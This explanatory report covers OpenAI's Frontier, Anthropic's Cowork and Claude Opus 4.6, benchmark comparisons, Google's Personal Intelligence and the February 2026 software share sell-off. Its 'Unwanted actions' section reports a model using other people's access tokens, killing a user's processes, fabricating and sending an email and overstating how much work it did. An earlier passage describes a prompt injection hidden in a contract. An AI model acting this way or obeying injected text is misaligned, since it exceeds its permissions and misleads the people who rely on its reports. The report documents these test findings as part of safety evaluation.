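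Constellation also called Frontier "yet another agent builder and control tower tool". Microsoft had announced Agent 365, a system for managing agents, a few months earlier. ServiceNow had AI Control Tower, and Salesforce had Agentforce, which runs agents inside its CRM software. Jason Andersen of the research firm Moor Insights & Strategy wondered what OpenAI and Anthropic could offer to displace suppliers whose products already included similar tools. Thomas Randall of Info-Tech Research Group thought companies were more likely to standardise on a platform such as ServiceNow, which might use OpenAI's models but already ran much of their business.

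OpenAI answered that Frontier works across a company's systems, whereas many rival products keep agents inside one. Denise Dresser (2026) made this argument explicitly two months after the launch, writing in *The next phase of enterprise AI* that other products "embed agents within a single product or environment", while Frontier's agents move between systems. The argument has some force against Agentforce, because the sofa complaint involves customer records, payments and deliveries, which may sit in three companies' software. It has less force against Amazon's AgentCore, which is also a general platform. *Management for Agents* found a narrower difference from Agent 365, which concentrated on security and governance, while Frontier had more features for building, evaluating and improving agents.

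Other critics thought that OpenAI was trying to serve too many markets. Greg Osuri, founder of the cloud computing company Overclock Labs, told Axios that OpenAI's broad focus had brought early success but was "coming back to bite them". The Deep View's *OpenAI makes new enterprise play with Frontier* (2026) made the same complaint, listing consumers, healthcare, universities and businesses as its markets. Law, at IDC, said some customers doubted OpenAI's commitment to business software because of its consumer products, its reported hardware project with the former Apple designer Jony Ive, and its data centres. This matters to large companies because they may depend on a system for ten years and want to know that the supplier will keep maintaining it.

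Simo replied that OpenAI would not try to build every agent that companies need. It would provide the platform, and specialists such as Harvey and Abridge would bring their knowledge of law and medicine. OpenAI would then have fewer products to make, and the plan partly answers Ashley and colleagues' criticism that OpenAI lacked the established software companies' experience of particular industries. It does not settle how much money, computing power and management time OpenAI would give to business customers when ChatGPT needed those resources too, as it had during the code red two months earlier. Law thought that some recent appointments, including Dresser's, had reassured companies about this. Mark Beccue of the research firm Omdia was more doubtful. He told TechTarget that OpenAI's competitors already had account managers, contracts and customers' trust, and that building these "takes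 years".

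## What Anthropic and Google released in the same weeks

Anthropic released Claude Cowork about three weeks before Frontier. Cowork starts with one person and a folder of files, while Frontier starts with a company's systems and needs OpenAI's engineers to connect them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported on 13 January that only subscribers to Anthropic's Max plans, which cost $100 or $200 a month, could use Cowork at first.

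### An agent in a folder

Cowork grew out of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), developers had begun using Claude Code for almost everything else, so the company built a version for people who do not program. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, change and create files in it. For example, it can sort and rename the files in a downloads folder, turn screenshots into a spreadsheet of expenses, or draft a report from scattered notes.

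In Cowork, Claude makes a plan, works through it and reports on its progress, so the user doesn't have to paste text in and copy the answer out as in an ordinary chat. The user can queue more tasks while Claude works. Anthropic compared this to leaving messages for a coworker, and OpenAI later used the same word for Frontier's agents. Claude can also reach outside services through connectors, and websites through a browser extension.

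Anthropic opened Cowork to its cheaper Pro plan on 16 January and to Team and Enterprise customers on 23 January. When Frontier launched, employers could already give Cowork to staff with Macs, but the Windows version did not come out until 10 February.

On 30 January Anthropic added plugins, which adapt Cowork to a particular job (Axios, *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Personalizzare Cowork con i plugin*, a plugin can contain skills (instructions for a type of task), connectors, slash commands (typed shortcuts that start a task) and sub-agents, which take on part of the work. Anthropic released 11 plugins as open source, all of which its own teams had built and used. The legal plugin reviews documents, flags risks and tracks compliance. The marketing plugin drafts content and plans campaigns, the finance plugin builds financial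 models, and the sales plugin researches prospects and can draw on a company's CRM. Others cover customer support, product management, data analysis and biology research.

Suppose the furniture retailer's lawyer has 40 supplier contracts to check. She edits the legal plugin to include the company's standard terms and an instruction to flag any clause that lets a supplier raise prices without notice. She puts the contracts in a folder, types a command, and later opens a table of the clauses that need her attention. The plugin is a set of files that specify how a general model should do the job for her, so no software company had to write a contract-review program. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, linked the plugins to a steep fall in software companies' shares that week.

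### How Cowork differs from a company-wide platform

Through its connectors, Cowork can read some of the same systems as a Frontier agent, such as a CRM system. The larger difference is who sets up the agent and who is responsible for it. The lawyer using Cowork decides which folders and connectors Claude may use, and she is there to read the result. With Frontier, the company gives an agent its own identity and permissions, and the agent can handle sofa complaints without a particular employee asking it to.

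Anthropic's plugins and Frontier also share company knowledge differently. The plugins were at first stored on each user's machine, and Anthropic promised to release tools within weeks for sharing them across an organisation. If the retailer raised its refund limit from $500 to $700, every employee with a copy of the old rule would have to change it. Frontier's shared business context is supposed to let the company make that change once.

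Cowork's advantage was that a customer could start using it without a sales call, a price negotiation or a visit from an engineer. That suited the individual users who, by Menlo's count, often start a company's spending on AI applications. A company could try it with one lawyer and stop the next month if Cowork did not help.

Anthropic listed several risks of the desktop approach at launch. Claude asks before it takes significant actions, but it can delete files if the user tells it to, and it may misunderstand an instruction. Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the agent will read. A dishonest supplier might put a line of white text in a contract telling Claude to approve every clause. Limiting Claude to one folder restricts the damage such an attack can do, but it would not stop Claude from giving the lawyer an inaccurate table. Anthropic called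 the security of agents' real-world actions an active area of development and advised users to take precautions.

### What was new in Claude Opus 4.6

On 5 February, the day of the Frontier launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the newest version of its largest type of model. It was available in Cowork, Claude Code and the API, and cost the same as the previous Opus, at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Several changes addressed the tendency of agents on long jobs to accumulate more material than a model can use well.

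The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time, including the user's documents, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. Opus 4.6 was the first Opus model with a window of one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words, though the full window was in beta testing and available only on Anthropic's developer platform. Anthropic charged double for input when a prompt exceeded 200,000 tokens, so a request with 800,000 tokens of contracts cost $8 for input alone. An agent that sent the same contracts at each of 20 steps would cost $160 in input, less any discount for repeated text.

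A large window is useful only if the model can find things in it. Developers complain of "context rot", a decline in a model's performance as the text gets longer. Anthropic measured this with a test in which the model must retrieve a particular one of eight similar items hidden in up to a million tokens of text. Opus 4.6 scored 76%, and Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller Claude model, scored 18.5%. The comparison somewhat favors Opus because Sonnet is the cheaper type of model, but no earlier Opus had a million-token window to test. The improvement is large, but 76% is still too low for a lawyer who needs to find every risky clause.

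Compaction, also in beta, is for jobs that outgrow even that window. When a conversation nears a limit set by the developer, Claude replaces the older material with a summary and continues. An agent that has read 300 complaints can keep the conclusion that most double charges happened on Saturday evening and discard the individual messages. But the agent cannot know which details will matter later, so the summary might omit something important, such as a second, rarer fault mentioned in one complaint.

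Anthropic also introduced agent teams in Claude Code as a research preview. A developer can start several agents that divide a job, work in parallel and coordinate with each other. The developer can also take direct control of any agent. Anthropic recommended teams for tasks that split into independent parts and involve mostly reading, such as reviewing a large codebase. Writing is harder to divide because two agents editing the same file can undo each other's work.

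**Adaptive thinking** lets Opus 4.6 adjust how long it reasons before answering, depending on the request. Developers could previously only turn extended reasoning on or off, but now they can set a general effort level of low, medium, high or max. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report released with the model, gives results at different effort levels for one programming test, Terminal-Bench 2.0. Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% of attempts at max effort. It passed 61.1% at medium effort while producing 23% fewer tokens than at max, and 55.1% at low effort with 40% fewer. A company with thousands of routine tasks might reasonably accept the lower score to save money.

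Raising the effort setting did not always improve Opus 4.6's results. On MCP-Atlas, which tests how well a model uses outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, it scored 62.7% at high effort and 59.5% at max. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 62.3%. Anthropic acknowledged that the new model could overthink simple problems, adding cost and delay, and suggested medium effort for those.

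Anthropic aimed its office tools at people who never see these settings. It improved Claude in Excel, which can plan changes before making them, work out a structure for disorganised data and carry out several steps in one pass. It also released a preview of Claude in PowerPoint, which reads a presentation's layouts and fonts so that new slides match the company's style. An analyst could have Claude clean up sales figures in Excel and then turn them into slides. Both tools work inside Microsoft's programs, so employees didn't have to switch software.

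### "Vibe working"

Scott White, Anthropic's head of product for enterprise, called this kind of work "vibe working" in an interview with CNBC, which used the phrase in the headline of its report, *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.6*. White recalled how "vibe coding" had changed software engineering and said, "we are now transitioning almost into 'vibe working'", according to ARY News' *Claude Opus 4.6 debuts as Anthropic targets 'vibe working' shift*. In vibe coding, a person describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. Vibe working would apply the same approach to reports, budgets and presentations.

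White's "almost" was sensible, because office work is harder to check than code. A vibe coder can run the program to see whether it works, but a manager who asks for a market analysis cannot find a wrong growth rate in professional-looking slides without checking the sources, which may take as long as writing the analysis. Anthropic's tests of how honestly Opus 4.6 reports on its work were inconclusive. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much of a task it had completed more often than Opus 4.5 did in live conversations that users had rated or automatic filters had flagged, but less often when both models redid a set of older conversations.

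The phrase was also a sales pitch to the business customers Anthropic depended on. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said roughly 80% of its business came from companies, according to ARY News. That was about twice OpenAI's share. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's customers included Salesforce, which used Claude throughout its engineering organisation, and Accenture, with tens of thousands of developers. Many of these customers had come to Anthropic for programming. If Opus 4.6 could be as useful to a finance department as Claude Code had been to engineers, Anthropic could sell more to companies that already trusted it.

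### What the tests measured

Anthropic's announcement gave results from more than a dozen tests. Two of them, one for programming and one for office work, were especially relevant to the contest with OpenAI.

Researchers at Stanford University and the Laude Institute developed Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks at a computer's command line, where users type instructions instead of clicking on icons. The tasks come from areas such as software engineering, system administration, data processing and security. A model works in an isolated environment, and an automatic check determines whether it has succeeded. Anthropic ran each task 15 times, and Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% of the attempts.

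This was the best score Anthropic could report that morning, but its lead over OpenAI's existing models was uncertain. A model takes the test inside a harness, the program that passes it instructions and carries out its commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5% in the harness Anthropic used for Claude and 64.7% in OpenAI's own. Anthropic's lead was therefore eight points if both models used the same harness, but less than one if each used the harness that suited it. A business customer would normally use OpenAI's model with OpenAI's software, which is a reason to prefer the smaller figure.

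GDPval-AA tests models on office work, such as preparing a budget, a set of slides or a video production schedule. It uses 220 tasks from GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025 and which covers 44 occupations in nine industries. The testing company Artificial Analysis gives every model the same access to a command line and the web. An AI judge then compares two models' results for the same task without being told which model made which. The judge was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so the ratings reflect its preferences rather than those of paying clients.

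Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) gave the new model 1,606 points. The points are Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to turn wins and losses into a single scale. A rating has no meaning alone, but the difference between two ratings gives the expected result when the two meet. If *d* is the difference, the stronger side's expected share of wins is:

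1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Opus 4.6 was about 144 points ahead of GPT-5.2, OpenAI's main model at the time. With that lead, the judge would be expected to prefer Claude's work to GPT-5.2's in about 70% of comparisons, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−144/400)) is about 0.696. By the same formula, Opus 4.6's 190-point lead over Opus 4.5 means a preference of about 75%.

The 70% preference measures how often the judge preferred Claude's work, not how much better it was or whether it was good enough to use. Documents that were only slightly but reliably better would have received the same rating. Appearance may have helped Claude. Artificial Analysis praised the layout and colour of its production schedule, while GPT-5.2's was a plain table, though a client might care more about whether the dates were right.

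Opus 4.6 was also the most expensive model Artificial Analysis had run on the 220 tasks. It used about 160 million tokens, or more than 700,000 per task. GPT-5.2 used more tokens, but Claude's cost more per token.

### GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day

OpenAI released a competing model within hours. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) presented it as a programming agent that could also do other professional work on a computer, such as making slides and analyzing data. The model scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, nearly 12 points above Opus 4.6. The harness probably accounts for some of the gap. OpenAI's figure for the older GPT-5.2-Codex, 64.0%, is close to the one Anthropic obtained in OpenAI's harness, which suggests OpenAI used that harness for both models. If the harness added the same seven points to the new model's score, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 70% in the harness Anthropic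 used, still ahead of Opus 4.6.

OSWorld-Verified tests whether a model can complete tasks on a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. People score about 72%. Opus 4.6 initially led OpenAI's model by 72.7% to 64.7%. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March, it raised the older model's score to 74.0%, above that of Opus 4.6. OpenAI had not changed the older model, but had added a setting that let it see screenshots at full resolution.

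OpenAI also published further results for GPT-5.3-Codex at that time, which allow a comparison on four tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Complete tasks at the command line | 65.4% | 77.3% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Complete tasks on a desktop computer | 72.7% | 64.7%, later 74.0% |
| BrowseComp | Find obscure information on the web | 83.7% | 77.3% |
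| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.3% | 92.6% |

Each company tested its own model with its own software and settings, so differences of one or two points mean little. Larger differences suggest that OpenAI's model was better at command-line programming and Anthropic's at web research. In March, Anthropic lowered its BrowseComp score from 84.0% to 83.7% after finding three more answers that the model had reached by unintended means.

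Both companies reported GDPval figures of about 70%, but the figures measure different things. OpenAI's 70.9% for GPT-5.3-Codex is the share of tasks on which its work equalled or beat that of a human professional. Anthropic's 70% is the expected share of comparisons in which Opus 4.6 would beat GPT-5.2. Comparing the two figures therefore doesn't show which new model was better at office work. But GPT-5.3-Codex only matched GPT-5.2 on OpenAI's version of the test, so it probably still trailed Opus 4.6.

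Dan Shipper, who runs the technology publication Every, used Opus 4.6 to solve a programming problem in code he had never touched, and thought it could handle harder work of this kind than earlier models. He also found it less reliable than Codex and said it needed closer management. For a company that wants agents to work with little supervision, those weaknesses may matter more than the highest benchmark score.

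On 5 February, OpenAI offered GPT-5.3-Codex only through Codex on paid ChatGPT plans and said that API access would follow, so companies could not yet build the model into their own software. Opus 4.6 was already available that day through Anthropic's API and the major cloud platforms.

The order of these February results soon changed. On 17 February Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's new mid-sized model, just above Opus 4.6, although the gap was within the margin of error. By November, Anthropic had released four newer Opus models, and Opus 4.6 was outside the top 15 on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. Testers had also switched to harder versions of Terminal-Bench.

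### Unwanted actions in Anthropic's tests

Some Anthropic employees who used versions of Opus 4.6 in their work before its release reported that it went too far to finish tasks. In one case Anthropic describes, an employee asked the model to submit a code change to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The model had no login, and instead of asking for one, it found and used an access token that it had identified as another employee's. In another case, when it needed to consult an internal knowledge base, it found a Slack token on the computer and posted a question in a public channel from its user's account. It once shut down all of a user's processes on a system after concluding that one of them had failed.

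Anthropic studied this behaviour in office tasks by setting up desktop tests in which the intended solution was impossible. Asked to forward an email that did not exist, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote the email from invented information and sent it. Asked to label an issue in a code repository that did not exist, it created both the repository and the issue. It took such unapproved steps more often than earlier Claude models, even when its instructions discouraged them. However, it was slightly less likely than Opus 4.5 to exploit the more blatant shortcuts that Anthropic had planted, such as stolen credentials.

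Anthropic concluded that these problems were not serious enough to affect the release. Its tests made tasks impossible on purpose, so the rates do not predict how often an ordinary user would see an invented email. But broken links and missing files are common in offices, and an employee who has asked for a finished result may not look closely at how the model obtained it. The GitHub case also shows a limit of the identity controls that OpenAI was selling with Frontier. If the furniture retailer's agent is barred from changing bank details but can find the password of someone who is allowed to, its own permissions no longer protect the customer. The retailer would also have to keep such credentials out of the agent's reach.

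OpenAI used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to debug the model's training and analyse test results. Anthropic, under time pressure, also used Opus 4.6 to fix the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic warned that a model with bad aims could in principle influence its own tests this way, but found no sign that Opus 4.6 had done so.

### The Super Bowl dispute

The rivalry became public in the same week, over advertising. Anthropic released four commercials, two of them for the Super Bowl on 8 February, in which human actors played chatbots that interrupted their advice to sell something. Each ended with the words "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." THE Journal's *Anthropic Criticizes OpenAI Ad Strategy in Super Bowl Campaign* (2026) reported Anthropic's promise that users would see no advertisements beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers.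 Altman called the commercials "funny" but "clearly dishonest", according to Fortune (2026), and said OpenAI would never run advertisements of that kind. Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026) quoted him calling Anthropic "authoritarian" and accusing it of selling "an expensive product to rich people". OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in a cheaper version of ChatGPT, but its stated rules, summarised in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'*, kept them clearly labelled and separate from the answers. The commercials were right that advertising was coming but misleading about the form OpenAI had announced. The dispute had little bearing on business customers because OpenAI excluded ChatGPT Enterprise from advertising.

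### Google's use of personal data

Hundreds of millions of people already kept their email, photographs and search history with Google, an advantage that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily match. On 14 January 2026, Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets its Gemini assistant draw on that material. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) described a beta version for paying subscribers in the United States that could connect to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search.

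Josh Woodward, the Google vice president who wrote the post, gave an example from a tyre shop. He did not know the tyre size for his 2019 Honda minivan and asked Gemini. He noted that any chatbot could look up the size, but Gemini also suggested all-weather tyres because his photographs showed family road trips to Oklahoma. When the shop needed his number plate, Gemini read it from a photograph, and it found the van's exact model version in his email.

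On 22 January, Google extended the feature to AI Mode, the conversational part of its search engine, as Bloomberg reported that day in *Google Lets Users Tailor AI Search With Data From Photos, Email* (2026). The search version began with Gmail and Photos. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* gives the example of a family holiday, for which AI Mode can use a hotel booking in Gmail and many pictures of ice cream in Photos to suggest an old-fashioned ice cream parlour near the hotel. Google included both launches in *The latest AI news we announced in January* (2026), a summary published on 4 February, the day before Frontier and Opus 4.6 appeared. It began offering the feature to free users in the United States, in AI Mode, the Gemini app and Chrome, on 17 March, when it published *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026).

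### Consent and training

Google leaves the connections off by default. Users choose which applications to connect, can disconnect them later, and can ask Gemini to answer without personal data. Woodward also wrote that Gemini tries to show which email or photograph it used, so that users can check. Only the account holder gives consent, although inboxes and photo libraries also contain other people's messages and faces.

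In all its posts for the public, Google says that it does not train its models "directly" on a user's Gmail inbox or Photos library, but does train them on "limited info", such as what users ask Gemini and what Gemini replies. Woodward explained that in the minivan example, Google does not train on the photograph of the number plate but may train on the conversation about it, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal details.

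Venkatachary (2026) wrote in *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's technical paper on the feature, that Google also trains on "summaries, excerpts and inferences" that help answer a user's questions. This is compatible with the posts, because an excerpt from an email is not the whole inbox. But a reader of the posts could easily conclude that no email text would reach the training process, and the paper indicates that some can. If someone asks Gemini when her hospital appointment is, the sentence containing the date might be such an excerpt. Woodward's assurance about filtering applied to the conversation, and Venkatachary did not repeat it for excerpts.

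### Why context helps at home and at work

A model's training gives it general knowledge, but not private facts such as which van Woodward drives or the furniture retailer's refund limit. These facts change over time and are scattered among systems that were not designed to work together. Personal Intelligence collects them for one person, much as Frontier's business context is meant to collect them for a company.

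Even models with large context windows need a system to select relevant data. Gemini 3, like Opus 4.6, can take in a million tokens, but Venkatachary wrote that one person's emails and photographs often amount to many times more. Google uses "context packing", in which the system searches the user's data for what seems relevant, condenses it, and gives the model only the result. To recommend restaurants near a hotel, Gemini looks for the booking, the flight times and past restaurant reservations, and leaves out the other 50,000 emails. A large company has even more records, so its agents depend more on this selection.

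The selection can go wrong in ways that would be familiar to anyone who has worked with company records. Venkatachary listed errors that Google had found in its own tests:

- Gemini may take a receipt as proof that the user likes heavy metal, when the concert tickets were a present for his brother.
- It may recommend the sequel to a book that the user bought and returned the next day.
- It may suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has left.
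- It may forget a correction and recommend a steakhouse again a week later.

Each has a business equivalent. An agent that reads the confirmation of a customer's sofa order but misses the cancellation could still send her the sofa or bill her for it.

The comparison has limits. A consumer usually recognises a mistake about her own life and loses little from a bad restaurant tip. An employee may not know that the agent has used last year's refund policy, and the customer bears the cost. Permissions are also simpler at home, where one person may see everything in the account. In a company, the agent may show everyone's salary to the finance director but must withhold it from the warehouse manager. This is part of the reason Google did not simply extend Personal Intelligence to business accounts. All its announcements excluded Workspace, the version of Gmail and Google's other office software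 that companies rent.

### Google's product for companies

Google launched its own product for business customers, Gemini Enterprise, before OpenAI launched Frontier. It came out on 9 October 2025, three days after Altman announced OpenAI's turn to business customers. *Introducing Gemini Enterprise* (Kurian, 2025) described a chat service for employees that connects to company data in Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, Salesforce and SAP. It came with ready-made agents for research and data analysis, and a tool that let employees who do not program build their own. Administrators could see, secure and audit all the agents from one place.

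Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, wrote that AI had been "stuck in silos" and that some companies sold "the pieces, not the platform", much the same argument that OpenAI would make four months later. He also announced Delta, a team of Google engineers who would work alongside customers' staff, as OpenAI's forward deployed engineers do. Harvey, later one of OpenAI's Frontier Partners, appeared in Google's announcement as a business that used Gemini.

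Google could therefore offer large companies most of what OpenAI announced in February, along with the cloud computing many of them already used. But it lacked a simple account of how the parts fitted together. Developers could build an agent by several routes, including a platform called Vertex AI, and one told TechTarget that it was hard to know when to use each. On 22 April 2026 Google replaced Vertex AI with the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which SiliconANGLE's *With Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google brings agentic development and control* (2026) described as a single place to build and control agents. The new controls included Agent Identity, Agent Registry and Agent Gateway. TechTarget judged that they were not entirely new, because so many companies were already selling something similar.

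## The fall in software shares and the argument over business software

Software shares fell sharply in the week OpenAI launched Frontier and Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.6, but the selling had begun before either release. Investors had worried for months that AI agents would do the work that companies rent software to do. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, a fund of software shares, lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to Reinicke, Easton and Ren in *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*.

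### Ten days of selling

Software shares fell most steeply from 28 January to 5 February. Microsoft published its earnings on the evening of 28 January, and its shares fell 10% the next day. This cut its market value by $357 billion, the second-largest one-day loss in stock market history. Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s $357 Billion Rout Is Worst Since Deepseek Hit Nvidia* (2026) linked the drop to record spending on AI and slower growth in Microsoft's cloud business.

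Anthropic released Cowork's plugins on Friday 30 January, and heavy selling followed on Tuesday 3 February. It began in London, before the New York market opened, with the credit data company Experian, the legal publisher RELX and London Stock Exchange Group, which sells financial data. Shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had their largest one-day fall on record. Reinicke and colleagues also reported steep falls at investment firms that own software companies or lend to them, such as Blue Owl, which dropped as much as 13% during the day.

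On Wednesday 4 February the selling reached Asia and Australia. Infosys, an Indian company that writes and maintains software for other businesses, lost 7.1%, and the accounting software maker Xero fell as much as 16% in Sydney, as Easton, Ren and Reinicke reported in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*. In the United States, the S&P 500 software and services index, which covers the largest American companies in the industry, fell only 0.73% that day, according to *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears*.

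OpenAI launched Frontier and released GPT-5.3-Codex on Thursday 5 February, the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The index fell another 4.6%. Nolan reported that shares in FactSet, which sells financial data and analysis, dropped 10% after the release of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had promoted for financial research. Software shares recovered about 2% on Friday.

Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed After Anthropic Debuts Claude Legal*, Fortune (2026) and Singh and Ahmed, who covered the sell-off for Reuters, reported the changes on Tuesday and Thursday:

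| | Tuesday 3 February | Thursday 5 February |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | −16% | −5.6% |
| RELX | −14% | +2.9% |
| Wolters Kluwer (legal and tax publisher) | −13% | +2% |
| ServiceNow | −7.0% | −7.6% |
| Salesforce | −6.9% | −4.7% |
| Microsoft | −2.9% | −5% |
| S&P 500 software and services index | nearly −4% | −4.6% |

### Why the totals differ

News reports put the total loss at between $285 billion and $2 trillion, mostly because they counted different periods and companies. The $285 billion covers a single day, Tuesday 3 February, and includes financial services and asset management companies as well as software. The trillion-dollar figures cover about a week. Before trading began on 5 February, Ford and Reinicke (2026), in *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path*, reported a loss of "almost $1 trillion" for the companies in the iShares fund. After trading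 ended that day, Singh and Ahmed reported about the same loss for the S&P 500 index.

| Loss | Period | Shares counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $285 billion | 3 February | Software, financial services and asset managers | Reinicke and colleagues |
| $300 billion | 3 February | Technology companies | Fortune |
| About $830 billion | 28 January to 4 February | S&P 500 software and services index | *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* |
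| Almost $1 trillion | Seven days, reported early on 5 February | Companies in the iShares software fund | Ford and Reinicke |
| About $1 trillion | 28 January to 5 February | S&P 500 software and services index | Singh and Ahmed |

Edwards (2026), in *Why that $2 trillion software stock wipeout didn’t derail the AI bull*, put software companies' loss in value at $2 trillion in the first week of February alone. That is twice what the index lost over a longer period, so the figure probably includes many more companies or starts from an earlier date.

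### What the timing shows about the cause

OpenAI launched Frontier after the index had already lost about $830 billion of the $1 trillion, so Frontier cannot have caused most of the fall. Anthropic's plugins cannot account for the whole trillion either, because Microsoft, which is in the index, lost $357 billion in market value the day before their release. That leaves roughly $640 billion for the days that followed, so Nolan's headline that Claude triggered "a trillion-dollar selloff" overstated Anthropic's effect.

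The pattern of losses on 3 February is better evidence than the dates that investors were reacting to Anthropic in particular. Shares in companies that sell legal information fell 13% to 16%, while Microsoft, which sells little to lawyers, fell less than 3%. General anxiety about technology would not explain that difference. On 24 February Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from Salesforce, LegalZoom and others, and the chief executive of Thomson Reuters joined a customer panel at the event. Thomson Reuters shares gained 11% and RELX 5.5%, according to the Law Gazette. These gains also suggest a reaction to Anthropic, which now looked like a partner to these companies rather than a competitor.

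The cause of the fall is less certain for the rest of the software industry. Fortune attributed the losses of 3 February to Palantir, a data analysis company whose executives had argued on a recent earnings call that AI could now write and manage business software well enough to make many suppliers irrelevant. Investors were also moving money out of technology and into energy, industry and consumer goods. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Ford and Reinicke that falling prices led more people to sell.

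The effect of the 5 February releases is even harder to isolate, because there were three of them and bitcoin fell 13% at the same time. FactSet's drop is consistent with investors reacting to the financial uses of Opus 4.6, and Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026) linked the two. London Stock Exchange Group's shares rose 5.8% that day, but London trading ends before noon in New York, so its investors may have had little time to react.

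Ford and Reinicke pointed out that neither ServiceNow nor Salesforce had missed its earnings targets or reported losing customers to AI. A share price can fall without such news because it depends on the profits investors expect over many years. In a simple model, a company's value is next year's profit divided by the difference between the return investors require and the growth rate they expect. If they require 10% and expect profits to grow by 5% a year, the company is worth 20 times next year's profit. If they lower the expected growth to 3%, it is worth about 14 times that profit, or 29% less.

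For the same reason, one good quarter could not end investors' doubts. Thomson Reuters reported results in line with forecasts on 5 February and raised its dividend, but its shares still fell. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, told Singh and Ahmed that near-term results would in many cases be "insufficient to disprove the long-term downside risk".

### How an agent could cut a software company's income

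The most direct threat is to per-seat pricing. Suppose a furniture retailer pays $150 a month for each of 1,000 seats of CRM software, or $1.8 million a year. It then sets up agents to update customer records, and 300 employees no longer need to log in. If the retailer gives up those seats, the software company loses $540,000 a year, or 30% of its income from this customer, but it still has to store the records and keep the system running for the agents.

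The software company could instead charge for each task the agents handle. If each of the 300 employees handled 2,000 tasks a year, the agents now handle 600,000, and 90 cents per task would exactly replace the lost income. At 50 cents the company would recover only $300,000, and at $1.20 it would earn $180,000 more than before. It could also make up the loss by raising the price of the remaining 700 seats to about $214 a month each, but the retailer might then look for another supplier.

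The loss might take years to appear. If the retailer had signed a three-year contract at the start of 2026, it would owe the full $1.8 million a year until the end of 2028, no matter how few employees logged in.

An agent can also cost a software company revenue when a customer keeps all its seats. Salesforce and Microsoft want existing customers to pay extra for the agents they sell. A retailer that already uses Frontier or Claude for that work could keep all 1,000 seats but decline the upgrade. The software company would then keep its existing income but lose the growth that investors had expected. Goldman noted this possibility in Fortune when Frontier launched.

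A company could even have AI write a replacement for the software it rents. *US software stocks scale fresh 2026 highs as AI disruption worries fade* (Jose, 2026) attributes the sell-off that traders called the "SaaSpocalypse" to fear that companies would do this. A company that did so would save the subscription fee but have to fix, secure and update the program itself.

### Who would control the customer

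Investors' case for selling was based on how quickly AI had changed programming. Ford and Reinicke quoted Jackson Ader, an analyst at KeyBanc, who wrote of Anthropic's plugins that "while today it's legal tech, tomorrow it might be sales or marketing or finance". Startups such as Harvey and Legora had sold AI tools to lawyers for years without causing such a fall. Reinicke and colleagues explained that those startups depend on other companies' models, whereas Anthropic builds its own and can adapt them to one profession after another. Anthropic could enter a new market so cheaply that investors had reason to sell even if they did not believe a set of instruction files could replace Westlaw.

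Fidji Simo argued that Frontier would help established software companies by bringing their agents to large firms. That would help companies that sell agents more than those that sell seats. In the invented example, the CRM company could sell the retailer an agent through Frontier and still lose the $540,000. It would also depend on OpenAI, which sells competing agents, for access to its customer.

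Salesforce and Microsoft bet that customers would prefer agents built into the systems where they keep their records. If a salesperson may see only her own accounts, an agent inside the CRM system can follow the same rule, while an outside platform has to reproduce it and update it whenever she changes jobs. Desiree Motamedi, Salesforce's chief product marketing officer, made this point in December, saying that customers' existing permissions, workflows and controls "carry through" when they connect outside assistants such as ChatGPT to Salesforce (Wheatley, 2026, *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter*).

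Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, said that AI models are probabilistic and can produce different results from the same request, so companies still need workflow software to make outcomes consistent. Li (2026), in *Software Stocks Enter Bear Market On AI Disruption Fear With ServiceNow Plunging*, quoted him describing ServiceNow as "the semantic layer that makes AI ubiquitous in the enterprise". A week later, OpenAI used the term "semantic layer" for Frontier. Both companies wanted their software to hold the definitions and rules that every agent would depend on.

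Customers will not necessarily pay for agents just because the agents are kept close to the records. In January 2026, Microsoft had 15 million paying users of its Copilot assistant, out of hundreds of millions who used its other software.

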